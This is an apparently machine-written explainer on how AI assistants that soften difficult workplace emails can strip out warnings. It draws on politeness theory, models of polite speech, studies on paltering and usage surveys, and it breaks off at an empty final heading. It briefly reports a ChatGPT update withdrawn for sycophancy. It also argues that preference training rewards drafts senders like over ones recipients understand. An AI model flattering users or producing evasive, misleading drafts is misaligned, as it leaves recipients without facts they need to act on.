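# How AI assistants should help with difficult workplace messages without enabling evasion

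## Difficult workplace messages and the assistants that draft them

A difficult workplace message tells a colleague, client or superior something unwelcome when the sender and recipient must go on working together. Critical feedback is the usual example, but apologies, refusals and warnings to a boss also qualify. Many people now write such messages with an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot that uses a large language model to write or rewrite text on request. They often ask the assistant to make a draft sound more diplomatic. It can do that by making a hard point easier to take in or by removing it, and both results can look equally polished.

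The sender is the user who asks for the draft and sends it under their own name. The recipient reads the message, has to act on it, and usually takes no part in the conversation with the assistant.

### Why these messages are hard to write

*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kippist and Duarte, who call a workplace conversation difficult if it may cause discomfort, start a conflict or "detrimentally affect relationships". The effect on relationships matters most. A traveller complaining to an airline can be as harsh as they like because they will never meet the person who opens the email, but a manager who sends an engineer a warning will see them again on Monday. The manager therefore has reason to soften the message but also to make it clear, since a warning so vague that the engineer misses it will cause both of them more trouble in a month's time.

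Writing makes misunderstanding more likely. Yao and colleagues cite work by Kruger and others showing that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in email, because senders "hear" their own meaning as they type while the recipient has only the words. This finding is usually applied to sarcasm or warmth, but it ought to apply to hints as well. A sender who believes they have clearly hinted at a serious problem may not have conveyed it at all.

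Senders also struggle to tell an assistant what they want. Yao and colleagues watched eight people write 24 emails with AI writing tools, on tasks such as asking for a raise or ending a collaboration. Some wrote long prompts full of background, and one described spending 20 minutes on the nuances before writing anything. Others typed a single label such as "polite" and then found that the draft missed what they meant. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but the one-word request is more worrying because it tells the assistant what tone to use without explaining what the message has to achieve.

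*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the sociologist Robert Jackall's account of the unwritten rules of corporate life in his 1988 book *Moral Mazes*. A manager who reports a serious problem up the chain risks making the boss look negligent for not having caught it. So managers learn to "float" the information through informal channels until the right people know and nobody is on record as having delivered the bad news. The paper argues that this indirection is how managers communicate the problem, not a failure to communicate it. That may be true in a company where informal talk reliably reaches the person who decides, but an assistant drafting one email sees none of that talk and can't know whether the recipient has heard enough to understand a hint.

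### Three cases

The following cases are invented. Power runs in a different direction in each.

A manager must tell an engineer that three missed deadlines have put his job at risk. The manager wants him to improve and stay, so sending a hurtful email seems like a mistake. But if the engineer reads the email as general remarks about planning, he loses the chance to change course in time.

A team lead must apologise to a client for deleting data. The client can take its business elsewhere, and the team lead may worry about the consequences of admitting fault. But the client needs to decide whether to start rebuilding its files tonight, and an email expressing regret for "any inconvenience" does not help it do that.

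An engineer must warn a director that a backup restore test failed a week before launch. A restore test checks whether a team can recover its data from the stored copies, so a failure means the copies may be useless when somebody needs them. The warning is an escalation, a message that takes a problem to someone with more authority so that they act on it. The director, unlike the engineer, can delay the launch. A bad draft could also hurt customers who never see it, because the product will hold their data.

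### Core content, tact and evasion

The core content is what the recipient needs from the message: the facts, their severity, who is responsible, the consequences, and the action the sender requests.

| | Deadline warning | Apology to the client | Restore warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The engineer missed three deadlines | The team deleted the client's data; which data, and when | The restore test failed |
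| Severity | His job is at risk | Whether the team can recover the data | The team may be unable to recover data after a failure |
| Responsibility | The work was his to deliver | The team made the error | Who must fix the backups, and who decides about the launch |
| Consequences | What happens if he misses another deadline | What the client can no longer do | What customers could lose if the launch goes ahead |
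| Action | What he must deliver, and by when | What the team will do, and what the client should do now | Delay the launch, or accept the risk knowingly |

As a rough test, something belongs in the table if the recipient would act differently without it. The table would therefore include the date of the next deadline but not the manager's exasperation.

Employers' own guidance tends to cover part of this. The University of Michigan's human resources office recommends AI tools to supervisors for such emails and tells them to check and adapt every draft before sending it. Its *Drafting difficult employee emails* lists expectations, timelines, next steps and available resources among the essential elements. These are sensible items, but they all concern what happens next, so a draft could include all four and still leave out that the engineer's job is at risk.

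Softening is wording that makes a message less threatening, such as hedges ("it may be worth checking"), praise, passive verbs ("some records were affected"), and indirect requests ("I wonder whether we could"). The term is neutral. Softening counts as tact when the recipient can still work out the core content. Evasion is wording or omission that spares the sender a hard statement and leaves the recipient without core content. Candor means stating the core content clearly enough that the recipient doesn't have to guess.

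Suppose the manager writes, "I know the last release was hard on you, and I want you to stay on this team. You have missed three deadlines. If you miss the next one, on the 14th, you could lose your job." This message is both tactful and candid, since it opens gently and still states the problem and the possible consequence. If the manager instead writes, "I'd love to explore how we can strengthen delivery going forward," the engineer could reasonably take it as a friendly invitation and not learn that his job is at risk.

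A harsh message isn't necessarily candid either. "Your work this quarter has been a disgrace" is blunt, but it contains no deadline, consequence or action for the engineer to take. An assistant that treated candor and tact as opposite ends of one scale would handle this badly, because the draft needs more of both.

The difficult word in these definitions is "recoverable". Whether a sentence is tactful or evasive depends partly on who reads it, and an assistant often knows very little about that person. A director who has worked with the engineer for ten years may read "we might want another look at restores before launch" as a warning, while one who joined in the spring may read it as a routine suggestion. A message can also be evasive without bad intent, as when a sender asks for a polite draft and sends it without noticing that it leaves out the warning. Whether an evasive message is also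 deceptive depends on what the sender means the recipient to believe.

Nguyen and colleagues use "tact" differently. They built a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer, and they call an email tactful when it gets its message across without over-communicating and creating trouble for later. In one scenario the player must refuse a new employee's request for a private office. Dwelling on the appeal of the open office counts as tactful and offering noise-cancelling headphones as less so, while the researchers judged it highly tactless to remind him how much more he now earns. Their scale penalises saying too much, but the restore warning is more likely to leave out something the reader needs.

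### How common such requests are

The large studies of usage logs sort requests by task, such as editing or summarising, which doesn't show how unwelcome the news in a message is. They can show how much workplace writing involves assistants, but only surveys can show what share of it is difficult.

The best-known log study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers on a representative sample of conversations. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, the sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and writing made up 40% of the work-related messages. Gizmodo reported that the writing category includes emails, documents and other communications, along with editing and translation. Among users in management and business jobs, writing made up 52% of work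 messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Under 30% of ChatGPT's consumer messages are work-related.

In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, critique, summarise or otherwise modify existing text. So the typical sender already has a draft, which may contain the core content in a clumsy or angry form. An assistant can remove that content while trying to improve the draft.

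Microsoft's data show a similar pattern in Copilot Chat, which people use almost entirely for work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 and found that almost a quarter asked for edits to text. In an earlier series, the share of prompts that refine existing content rose from under 22% to 28.5% between June and September 2025. Because the total number of prompts also changed, these shares do not show how much the number of edits grew. The share also varies by occupation, from 17% in software development and IT to 31% in human resources and administration and 38% in real estate and property management.

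The most useful figures on difficult messages come from Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?*, a survey of 921 US workers in June 2026. It found that 38% said they use AI to reply to awkward or difficult messages (45% of women and 29% of men), and 37% said they use it to soften or rephrase their tone. It also found that 14% said they had dropped strong opinions or pushback from their work messages since they began using AI, which bears directly on evasion. Omni Calculator is a commercial website and recruited respondents through an online research platform, whose members may be more willing than most people to try new software. But the survey asked about concrete tasks, so the answers are fairly easy to interpret.

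*AI writing use linked to weaker live chat confidence* (Laguilles, 2026) reported that 63% of 1,002 employed people surveyed in the US said they use AI to avoid difficult conversations at work. Preply, a language-learning company, commissioned the survey in May 2026 and has an interest in the result. In *As We Use AI For Writing, We Lose Confidence in Conversation*, Preply's own Enos concludes that workers need more practice in live conversation, with language learning as the model. Enos also words the finding more exactly, saying that 63% "have used" AI in this way and 29% have done so many times. The 63% therefore includes people who did it once.

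It also doesn't measure evasion. A manager who dreads the meeting and sends a clear written warning instead has avoided a conversation but still told the engineer everything he needs to know, though he may have deserved to hear it in person. In the same survey, 33.7% of daily AI users felt less confident giving critical feedback without AI, compared with 28.0% of workers overall. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether AI use wore down their confidence or people who already dreaded giving feedback turned to AI.

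Of the two numbers, Omni Calculator's 38% is the safer guide to how many US workers bring difficult messages to an assistant.

People often have good reasons for asking an assistant for a gentler draft, and it would be wrong to treat every such request as an attempt to dodge something. In a 2026 survey by The Predictive Index, a company that sells tools for managing staff, 42% of managers said they knew their message but had trouble phrasing it, according to HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?*. These managers need help only with the wording, which is the best situation for an assistant. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes people using AI to make client messages safer to send when tone, clarity or language put the relationship at risk. They revised the drafts to keep their own voice. One of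 them, a sales lead with dyslexia, answers most emails with AI.

### How an assistant learns to write

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, and in the process it picks up the conventions of business email. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model respond to a prompt, rates the responses, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This last stage, called preference training, trains a model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The rater can be the user, as when OpenAI added thumbs-up and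 thumbs-down clicks to the signals for an update in April 2025. It can also be another model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has Claude rank possible responses and can train later models on the rankings, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

The recipient of the email has no part in this procedure. A manager who clicks thumbs-up does so on reading the draft, probably before sending it. The engineer who reads it the next morning and doesn't grasp that his job is at risk cannot rate it. A careful rater can try to imagine how he would read it, and a developer can instruct raters to do so, but neither is the same as asking him what he understood. OpenAI does not discuss workplace email, so this is an inference from its account of training. The company did find that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and it withdrew the April 2025 update within days because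 the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users at the expense of good advice. In that case the people being flattered were at least the ones rating the responses, whereas the recipient of a drafted email has to act on text that the sender rated.

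## How polite wording changes what a reader understands

Whether the engineer can find the warning in a soft email depends on how the manager softened it and how the engineer interprets such wording. Most research on both starts from *Politeness* (1987), which presents Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of face, a person's public self-image. People want to protect their own face and usually other people's, but some things they have to say will damage it. Criticism and demands threaten the listener's face, while apologies threaten the speaker's.

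### Face and how people protect it

Terkourafi, a linguist at Leiden University, sums up face as the need to be liked by others (positive face) and the need to keep one's independence from them (negative face). The deadline warning threatens both, since the engineer learns from it that his work has disappointed people and what he must do by the 14th.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes positive politeness, which affirms the listener, for example with compliments or expressions of interest, from negative politeness, which reduces the imposition with hedges and indirect wording. ("Negative" does not mean critical here.) Brown and Levinson also describe going off record, which means choosing words that have an innocent reading. The listener then has to infer the point, and the speaker can deny having made it. A speaker can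 also be blunt or say nothing.

| Strategy | What the manager might write |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "You have missed three deadlines, and your job is at risk." |
| Positive politeness | "Your design work is some of the best we have, and I want to keep you. But you have missed three deadlines, and your job is at risk." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm sorry to press you in such a busy quarter, but could we talk about the three deadlines? I'm a little concerned this may affect your position." |
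| Off record | "I've been getting a lot of questions about delivery dates lately." |
| Silence | Nothing |

Positive politeness puts something kind in front of a warning, while negative politeness changes the warning itself, so that "your job is at risk" becomes "this may affect your position". That probably makes negative politeness the greater risk to the core message, though a manager can also bury a warning under four paragraphs of praise.

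Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers choose among these strategies by the weight of the threat, which they wrote as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture considers the act. The greater the weight, the less direct the speaker will be. The terms have no natural units, so the formula can rank situations but can't determine how soft a particular email should be.

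The restore warning scores high on all three terms because the engineer may barely know the director, the director has more power, and a delayed launch is a lot to ask for. Brown and Levinson would therefore expect very indirect wording in the one case where vagueness could make customers lose their data. Their formula doesn't include the harm a misunderstanding could do. Aidan Feeney, a psychologist at Queen's University Belfast, made much the same point in National Post's *Wellbeing*, saying that people become more polite as a situation becomes more serious, which makes confusion more likely.

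### A model of the polite speaker

Brown and Levinson's theory is stated in words, which makes it hard to test against data. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the conflict between honesty and kindness. In its main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts and has to choose a sentence to say to him. The model consists of a series of imagined people, each of whom reasons about the one before.

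The lowest level of the model is a literal listener, who takes words at face value. L₀(s | w) is the probability this listener gives to state s (the true rating) after hearing the words w.

Above the literal listener is a first speaker, who weighs informing against pleasing. The utility of a sentence for this speaker is

U(w; s, φ) = φ · ln L₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V(s) | w] − C(w)

The weight φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the speaker cares about informing. The logarithm is zero when the listener becomes certain of the truth, and it falls steeply as the listener comes to believe something else. E[V(s) | w] is how good the listener will expect the state to be, where V is the value of each state to them, so it rewards any sentence that makes the poem sound good whether or not it was. C(w) is a small cost for longer sentences. The speaker then picks sentences with probability

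S₁(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α · U(w; s, φ))

where a high α means that the speaker nearly always picks the sentence with the highest utility.

The next listener knows that speakers can be kind, and so tries to work out two things at once, the true state and the speaker's φ:

L₁(s, φ | w) ∝ S₁(w | s, φ) · P(s) · P(φ)

P(s) and P(φ) are what the listener believed beforehand. If Ann calls the poem "amazing", Bob can't tell whether it was good or Ann was being nice. If she calls it "terrible", he can be fairly sure it was, because nobody says that to be nice.

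At the top is a second speaker, who anticipates this suspicious listener and cares about a third thing, how she will look:

U₂(w) = ω₁ · ln L₁(s | w) + ω₂ · E[V(s) | w] + ω₃ · ln L₁(φ | w) − C(w)

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are for informing, pleasing and self-presentation, and this speaker now bases her expectations about the listener on L₁. In the self-presentation goal, φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that she wants the listener to see in her. A speaker who wants only to look kind overpraises, while one who wants only to look honest is harsher than a speaker who simply wants to inform. Yoon and colleagues speculate that whole groups could become overly critical for this reason. Indirect sentences such as "it wasn't terrible" work best when she wants to look both kind and honest.

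### A worked example

To work through the first speaker by hand, suppose a manager has to describe an engineer's project, which can be failing (state 0), in need of work (state 1) or fine (state 2). Each state's value is its number, and the project is failing. The probabilities are invented, and the example includes no penalty for longer sentences. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which fits the same kind of model to language models, also leaves out this penalty.

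| The project... | Literal listener's belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Log of the belief in state 0 | Expected value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is failing" | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "could be stronger" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.193φ |
| "is going well" | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | −3.912 | 1.88 | 1.88 − 5.792φ |

For "is going well", the expected value is 0.08 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 = 1.88, and the utility is −3.912φ + 1.88(1 − φ), which simplifies to the entry in the last column.

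The manager is most likely to choose the candid sentence when φ is above about 0.42, the vague one when φ is between about 0.30 and 0.42, and false praise when φ is below about 0.30. This is because the vague sentence is more likely than the candid one when 0.5 − 1.193φ is above zero, and false praise is more likely than the vague sentence when 1.88 − 5.792φ is greater than 0.5 − 1.193φ. The manager sometimes chooses a less likely sentence. For example, with φ at 0.35 and α at 10, the manager says "could be stronger" 65% of the time, "is failing" 28% of the time and "is going well" 7% of the time.

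Vagueness is the best choice only within a fairly narrow range. If the manager cares slightly less about informing the engineer, a false message becomes the best choice. The limits of that range depend on the invented numbers, and above all on the assumption that good news is worth more to the engineer than bad news he could act on. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a value function that accounted for future consequences could explain why informing people is often kind. For example, bad news can help an engineer who still has time to save his job.

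The engineer can also use the calculation to infer the project's state from the manager's sentence, provided that he knows the manager's φ and the manager always picks the sentence with the highest utility. A frank manager with φ at 0.6 calls a failing project "failing" and says "could be stronger" only when a project needs work. A gentle manager with φ at 0.35 says that a project in need of work "is going well", and says "could be stronger" only when a project is failing. An engineer who knows his manager well can therefore tell which state "could be stronger" describes.

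An engineer who doesn't know the manager can be misled by polite wording. If he treats all three states and every φ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, he should conclude from "could be stronger" that the project has only about a 17% chance of failing, compared with 50% for the literal listener. Thinking about the manager's motives has made him more complacent, because most of the managers he can imagine would have called a failing project "failing".

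This toy calculation suggests a drawback of AI drafting. Colleagues learn over time who is blunt and who is gentle, and adjust for it. If an assistant gives everyone's emails the same gentle voice, that knowledge stops being useful.

### What people chose

To test the full model, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the US online and gave each 12 scenarios like Ann and Bob's. These covered all four ratings and three goals for Ann: to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or to do both. Participants chose what Ann would most likely say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance.

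When the work was poor and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants used negation more than under either goal alone. For a performance that deserved zero hearts, they strongly favoured "it wasn't terrible" and "it wasn't bad". Murthy and colleagues illustrate the result with "not amazing", but an earlier version of the model had predicted that phrase. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants in the earlier study chose "it wasn't terrible" instead.

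The wording that people preferred, "It wasn't terrible," is false of an awful poem if read literally, while "It wasn't amazing" is true of one. The preferred wording therefore denies the bad news while hinting at it. Readers may partly see through this. In a small pilot for the 2017 study, people who read either sentence guessed a rating of about two hearts out of five, which is poor but still better than the lowest rating.

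The full model explained 97% of the variation in participants' choices. A model without the goal of pleasing explained 96%, one without self-presentation 92%, and one with only the goal of informing 83%. Because the first two were so close, the researchers also compared the models on a measure that penalises extra flexibility, and the full model was at least 50,000 times better than the next best. When Ann's goal was to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for pleasing and 0.54 for self-presentation. Even when her only goal was accuracy, self-presentation had a weight of 0.62. The three utilities are on different scales, so the weights aren't shares of a person's motives. But they suggest that people soften bad news partly to seem decent, which a sender can achieve whether or not the recipient understands the message.

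It is less clear how far this carries over to email. Participants in Yoon's study chose from eight sentences in scenarios about strangers, with nothing at stake. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models answer the same scenarios in their own words, 527 of the 1,248 responses judged the work with an adjective, as in Yoon's study, and only 35 of those 527 used negation. The use of phrases like "It wasn't terrible" therefore seems to result from the fixed list of choices. The conflict behind such phrases is probably more general, though some polite phrases are surely habit rather than calculation. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* proposes a model that considers a community's conventions as well as the speaker's own goals.

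### How readers interpret soft wording

Yoon's experiments are mostly about speakers. The best evidence on readers comes from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, who studied how people interpret the word "some". If a friend says some guests brought wine, most listeners conclude that not all did, since the friend could have said "all". But people also use "some" as a polite way to say "all" when the news is bad.

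In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) asked 53 students to imagine that they had written a poem for a club with five other members, and that one member then reported that "some people loved your poem" or "some people hated your poem". Only 17% thought it possible that everyone had loved the poem, while 42% thought it possible that everyone had hated it. Readers do allow for politeness, but most still ruled out the possibility that everyone hated the poem, and the rest agreed only that it was possible.

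A second experiment, with 120 students, tested whether the effect came from politeness or whether "some people hated it" is bad enough that nobody cares about the exact number. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely a speaker would be to say "some" if she knew that all six people felt that way. They allowed for politeness only when the chili or trip under discussion was their own. When they had made or organised it, the rating rose from 4.1 for "loved" to 5.6 for "hated". When somebody else had, the rating barely moved (3.9 and 4.3).

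In a third experiment, 50 students judged a speaker who said "some" while knowing it was all six. They found this inaccurate and dishonest, scoring it 3.0 out of 10 on average, against 7.1 when it was three of the six. Yet when the news was bad, they also found it kind (7.3, against 5.7). An assistant that asked readers only whether a draft was considerate would not find out whether it was accurate.

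Making allowance for politeness also seems to take effort. In *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011) gave similar scenarios to 356 students and asked half of them to remember a pattern of dots while answering. Without the memory task, 55% accepted that everyone might have hated the speech or trip, and 27% that everyone might have loved it. With the task, the figure was 44% whether the news was bad or good. Among students without the task, those who accepted that everyone might have hated the speech or trip took 13.9 seconds on average, compared with 10.2 for those who ruled it out.

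If this holds outside the laboratory, a director who reads the restore warning between two meetings is more likely to take "some issues with restores" at face value. The evidence isn't strong, though. The study used only two scenarios, and the drop from 55% to 44% is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

The main challenge to the earlier studies is that their yes and no answers couldn't separate understanding from belief, because the question was about what might be true. Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, point out that a reader can understand "some people hated your speech" to mean "not everyone did" and not believe it. The response times had the same problem, because the sentence and the question appeared on the screen together. When Mazzarella and colleagues showed the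 sentence and the question one after the other, they found that readers spent the extra time on the question, not the sentence. This fits their view that readers understand the reassurance quickly and then wonder whether to trust it.

Their argument is the stronger one, though the debate is still open, and their account is if anything worse for senders. A reader who merely distrusts "some", rather than understanding it as a polite "all", learns that the sender may be hiding something but not what it is, and may distrust the next email too. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* describes later studies that extended the work on "some" to other words, such as "or", and used other methods, including recordings of brain activity.

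Readers can also overcorrect for politeness. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine their doctor saying they would "possibly" soon develop deafness or insomnia, which are about equally common there. Sixty percent thought the doctor said "possibly" out of tact when the condition was deafness, compared with 17.4% when it was insomnia. On average, people who thought the doctor was being tactful took "possibly deaf" to mean a 74% probability, while those who thought the doctor was unsure took it to mean 55%. If the doctor was unsure, patients who assumed tact would be more frightened than they should be.

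The same mistake could happen at work. An engineer who writes that the backups are "possibly" unusable may be expressing real doubt, because nobody has finished the checks. A director who knows the engineer is polite might read the word as near-certainty and cancel the launch. A hedge can make a reader either overestimate or underestimate the risk, and an assistant that adds "possibly" to soften the tone makes it harder to recognise when the word expresses real doubt. It is less certain how often speakers use it out of tact, since *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that almost all the earlier research had looked at hearers.

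*The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011), a review of this evidence, concludes that the confusion can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous in an aircraft emergency or when a patient is choosing a treatment. The stakes of the missed deadlines fall in between. None of the experiments was about workplace email, and the participants were reacting to imaginary poems, trips and diagnoses, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the office. It does seem safe to assume that office readers also differ a great deal in how they interpret the same soft sentence.

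### Why senders don't notice

A sender who knew all this could still write an unclear message, because it is hard to judge one's own clarity. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments showing that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in email. The last two traced this overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's.

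The engineer in the worked example could decode a manager he knew well, but the manager may rely too much on that familiarity. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) argues that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate, and describes more egocentrism among friends than among strangers. A manager who has worked with the engineer for years may hint at something they would have spelled out to a new hire.

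An assistant doesn't remove this bias and could make it harder to catch. The manager who checks an AI draft already knows that the engineer's job is at risk, so they will read "this may affect your position" as a clear warning. Rereading the draft won't help much, because the manager will still know about the risk.

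## Where tact ends and deception begins

A manager who writes "this may affect your position" and honestly believes it is a clear warning has failed to communicate but hasn't deceived anyone, because deception needs some kind of intent. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, defines it as passing on information to mislead others "intentionally, knowingly, and/or purposely". "Purposely" covers people who never planned to deceive. Lupoli's example is a husband whose wife suddenly asks if he has ever cheated on her. He says no within a second and may work out his reasons afterwards. Similarly, a sender who asks an assistant to "make this a bit gentler" may want the warning gone without having quite decided to remove it.

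### Lies, true words and silence

Suppose the engineer who missed his deadlines emails his manager about the release and asks whether his job is safe, and the manager knows it isn't.

| Form | What the manager does | What the manager might write |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something they believe is false, in order to mislead | "Your job isn't at risk." |
| Misleading with true words | Writes something true that leaves a false belief, on purpose or by accident | "Your next performance review isn't until March." |
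| Paltering | Picks true words in order to create a false belief | "The client told me again this week how much they like your designs." |
| Omission | Leaves out something relevant, or lets a mistaken belief stand | "Thanks for the update on the release." |
| Vagueness | Uses words that would fit several situations | "Delivery is something we should all keep an eye on." |

Paltering means deliberately misleading someone with true statements. Omission is harder to judge because every email leaves out most of what the sender knows. An omission becomes a problem when it leaves out core content, and it becomes deception when the sender also intends the recipient to keep believing something false.

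In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how true words can mislead. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. They use this assumption to infer meanings the speaker hasn't stated, which Grice called implicatures. When the engineer asks about his job and hears about his designs, he assumes the answer is relevant and concludes that his designs will keep him employed.

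In Grice's best-known example, by contrast, implicature conveys the bad news. A professor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only his good English and regular attendance, and the reader concludes that he is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this because he knows what a reference should contain and notices what is missing. The engineer can't make a similar inference because he doesn't know that his manager has a warning to give.

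The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, is usually no better than lying. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks about peanuts, he truthfully replies that he didn't put any in. Few people would think better of George because his answer was true. The usual defence of misleading is that the listener drew the conclusion herself and could have asked another question. That defence has some force in a courtroom, where lawyers are supposed to press for exact answers, but not much when a manager misleads an engineer who trusts them. A rule against false statements therefore won't keep an assistant honest, because an assistant can remove the warning from an email while keeping every sentence true.

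### How palterers and their targets see it

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied how people judge the tactic from each side. In one experiment, 258 people online imagined buying or selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past four months. When the buyer asked about engine problems, the seller replied that the car drove smoothly and had started last week in freezing weather. Sellers rated their own ethics 3.4 out of 7, while buyers, after learning about the breakdowns, rated the seller's ethics 2.5.

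The gap was wider when real pairs negotiated a land sale by online chat. The buyers knew that the land would soon be open to commercial development and so worth much more. The researchers told some buyers to answer any question about their plans with a true but misleading statement, such as that they had only ever built homes. In the 98 pairs analysed, these buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8.

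Not all of that gap comes from paltering. Buyers instructed to answer honestly rated themselves 6.1, while sellers rated them 4.6, and the difference between the two gaps wasn't quite statistically significant. One reason may be that only about half of the "honest" buyers told the truth about their plans. A fifth of them paltered anyway, which suggests that some people don't feel that paltering breaks an instruction to be honest.

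People who were misled rated palterers as only slightly more honest than liars. In a face-to-face version with 80 students as sellers, trained research assistants played the buyer and told the truth, lied or paltered. Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% understood that the buyer wanted the land for commercial use, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. After learning the real plan, the sellers rated the truthful buyers' honesty at 6.0, the palterers' at 3.0 and the liars' at 2.3. The difference between palterers and liars wasn't statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

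People are also more willing to palter than to lie. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues gave 550 people a choice between admitting the car's faults and misleading the buyer. 71% chose to mislead when the option was a palter, compared with 55% when it was an outright lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale. So a sender who would never write "your job isn't at risk" may be comfortable with the line about the client and the designs.

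A direct question seems to raise the standard of honesty people apply. Sellers judged their own palter more harshly when the buyer had asked about the engine than when the buyer had only mentioned it (2.7 against 3.4). The paper's abstract attributes this view to the people misled, but everyone in that experiment imagined being the seller.

Harvard found that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, committed research misconduct in other papers. Gino disputes the finding. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, part of a project on who handled the data in Gino's papers, three of the four co-authors report that Gino helped collect data for only one of the eight studies, and the fourth doesn't know. That study was a survey of executives, 52% of whom said they paltered in at least some negotiations. It is best to set that figure aside, but the experiments don't depend on it.

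### The case for kind untruths

A manager who hides a warning may want to spare someone pain, and people judge that more leniently than misleading someone for money, as negotiators do. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, tested this with prosocial lies, which are meant to benefit the person who hears them. In their game, a sender learns a number and reports it to a partner. If the sender lies, the partner will probably get a dollar instead of nothing, and the sender loses 25 cents. The 196 participants each judged one sender, and they rated the liar's moral character at 5.0 out of 7 and the truth-teller's at 4.3.

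That comparison favours the liar, because the truth-teller was also being selfish. When the researchers varied honesty and motive separately, honest senders scored 5.0 on average and liars 4.0. Motive made a bigger difference, with generous senders scoring 5.2 and selfish ones 3.7. In a third experiment, lies that did nothing for the partner lowered the sender's rating. So observers valued honesty but forgave lies meant to help.

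Kind lies can build some forms of trust. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) found that people were more willing to pass money to someone who had told a helpful lie than to someone who had told a harmful truth. But as Lupoli notes, the lies damaged trust in the liar's integrity. A team might like a manager who is known for kind lies but no longer believe the manager's praise.

*Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) found that people accept lying, and want to be lied to themselves, when they think it prevents "unnecessary harm". Chicago Booth, where Levine works, describes such harm as emotional pain from a truth that has little long-term value and teaches the person nothing. If a colleague in an ill-fitting suit is about to give a presentation and has no time to change, many people would tell him the suit looks fine. Most people also accepted lies about trivial or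 subjective matters, and lies to people who were emotionally fragile or needed to concentrate on something important.

In one of Levine's scenarios, a manager has a list of people to lay off within a month, and an employee on the list drops in to ask about the reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie, but the share was 52% when the employee was getting married the next day. Nearly half still disagreed, and they had a point, because a couple about to spend their savings on a honeymoon might well want to know.

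Levine's standard does not justify leaving out the deadline warning, because the engineer can still save his job. Nor does it justify omitting most of a message's core content, since the recipient can act on it. It more easily justifies omitting minor details, such as the engineer having looked nervous in a meeting that is already over.

Senders are also poor judges of how much a truth will hurt. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, report that people consistently take hard truths better than expected, though needless ones, such as telling someone you dislike their gift, can harm a relationship. A sender who overestimates the hurt will dismiss too many truths as needless.

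### When the liar has to guess

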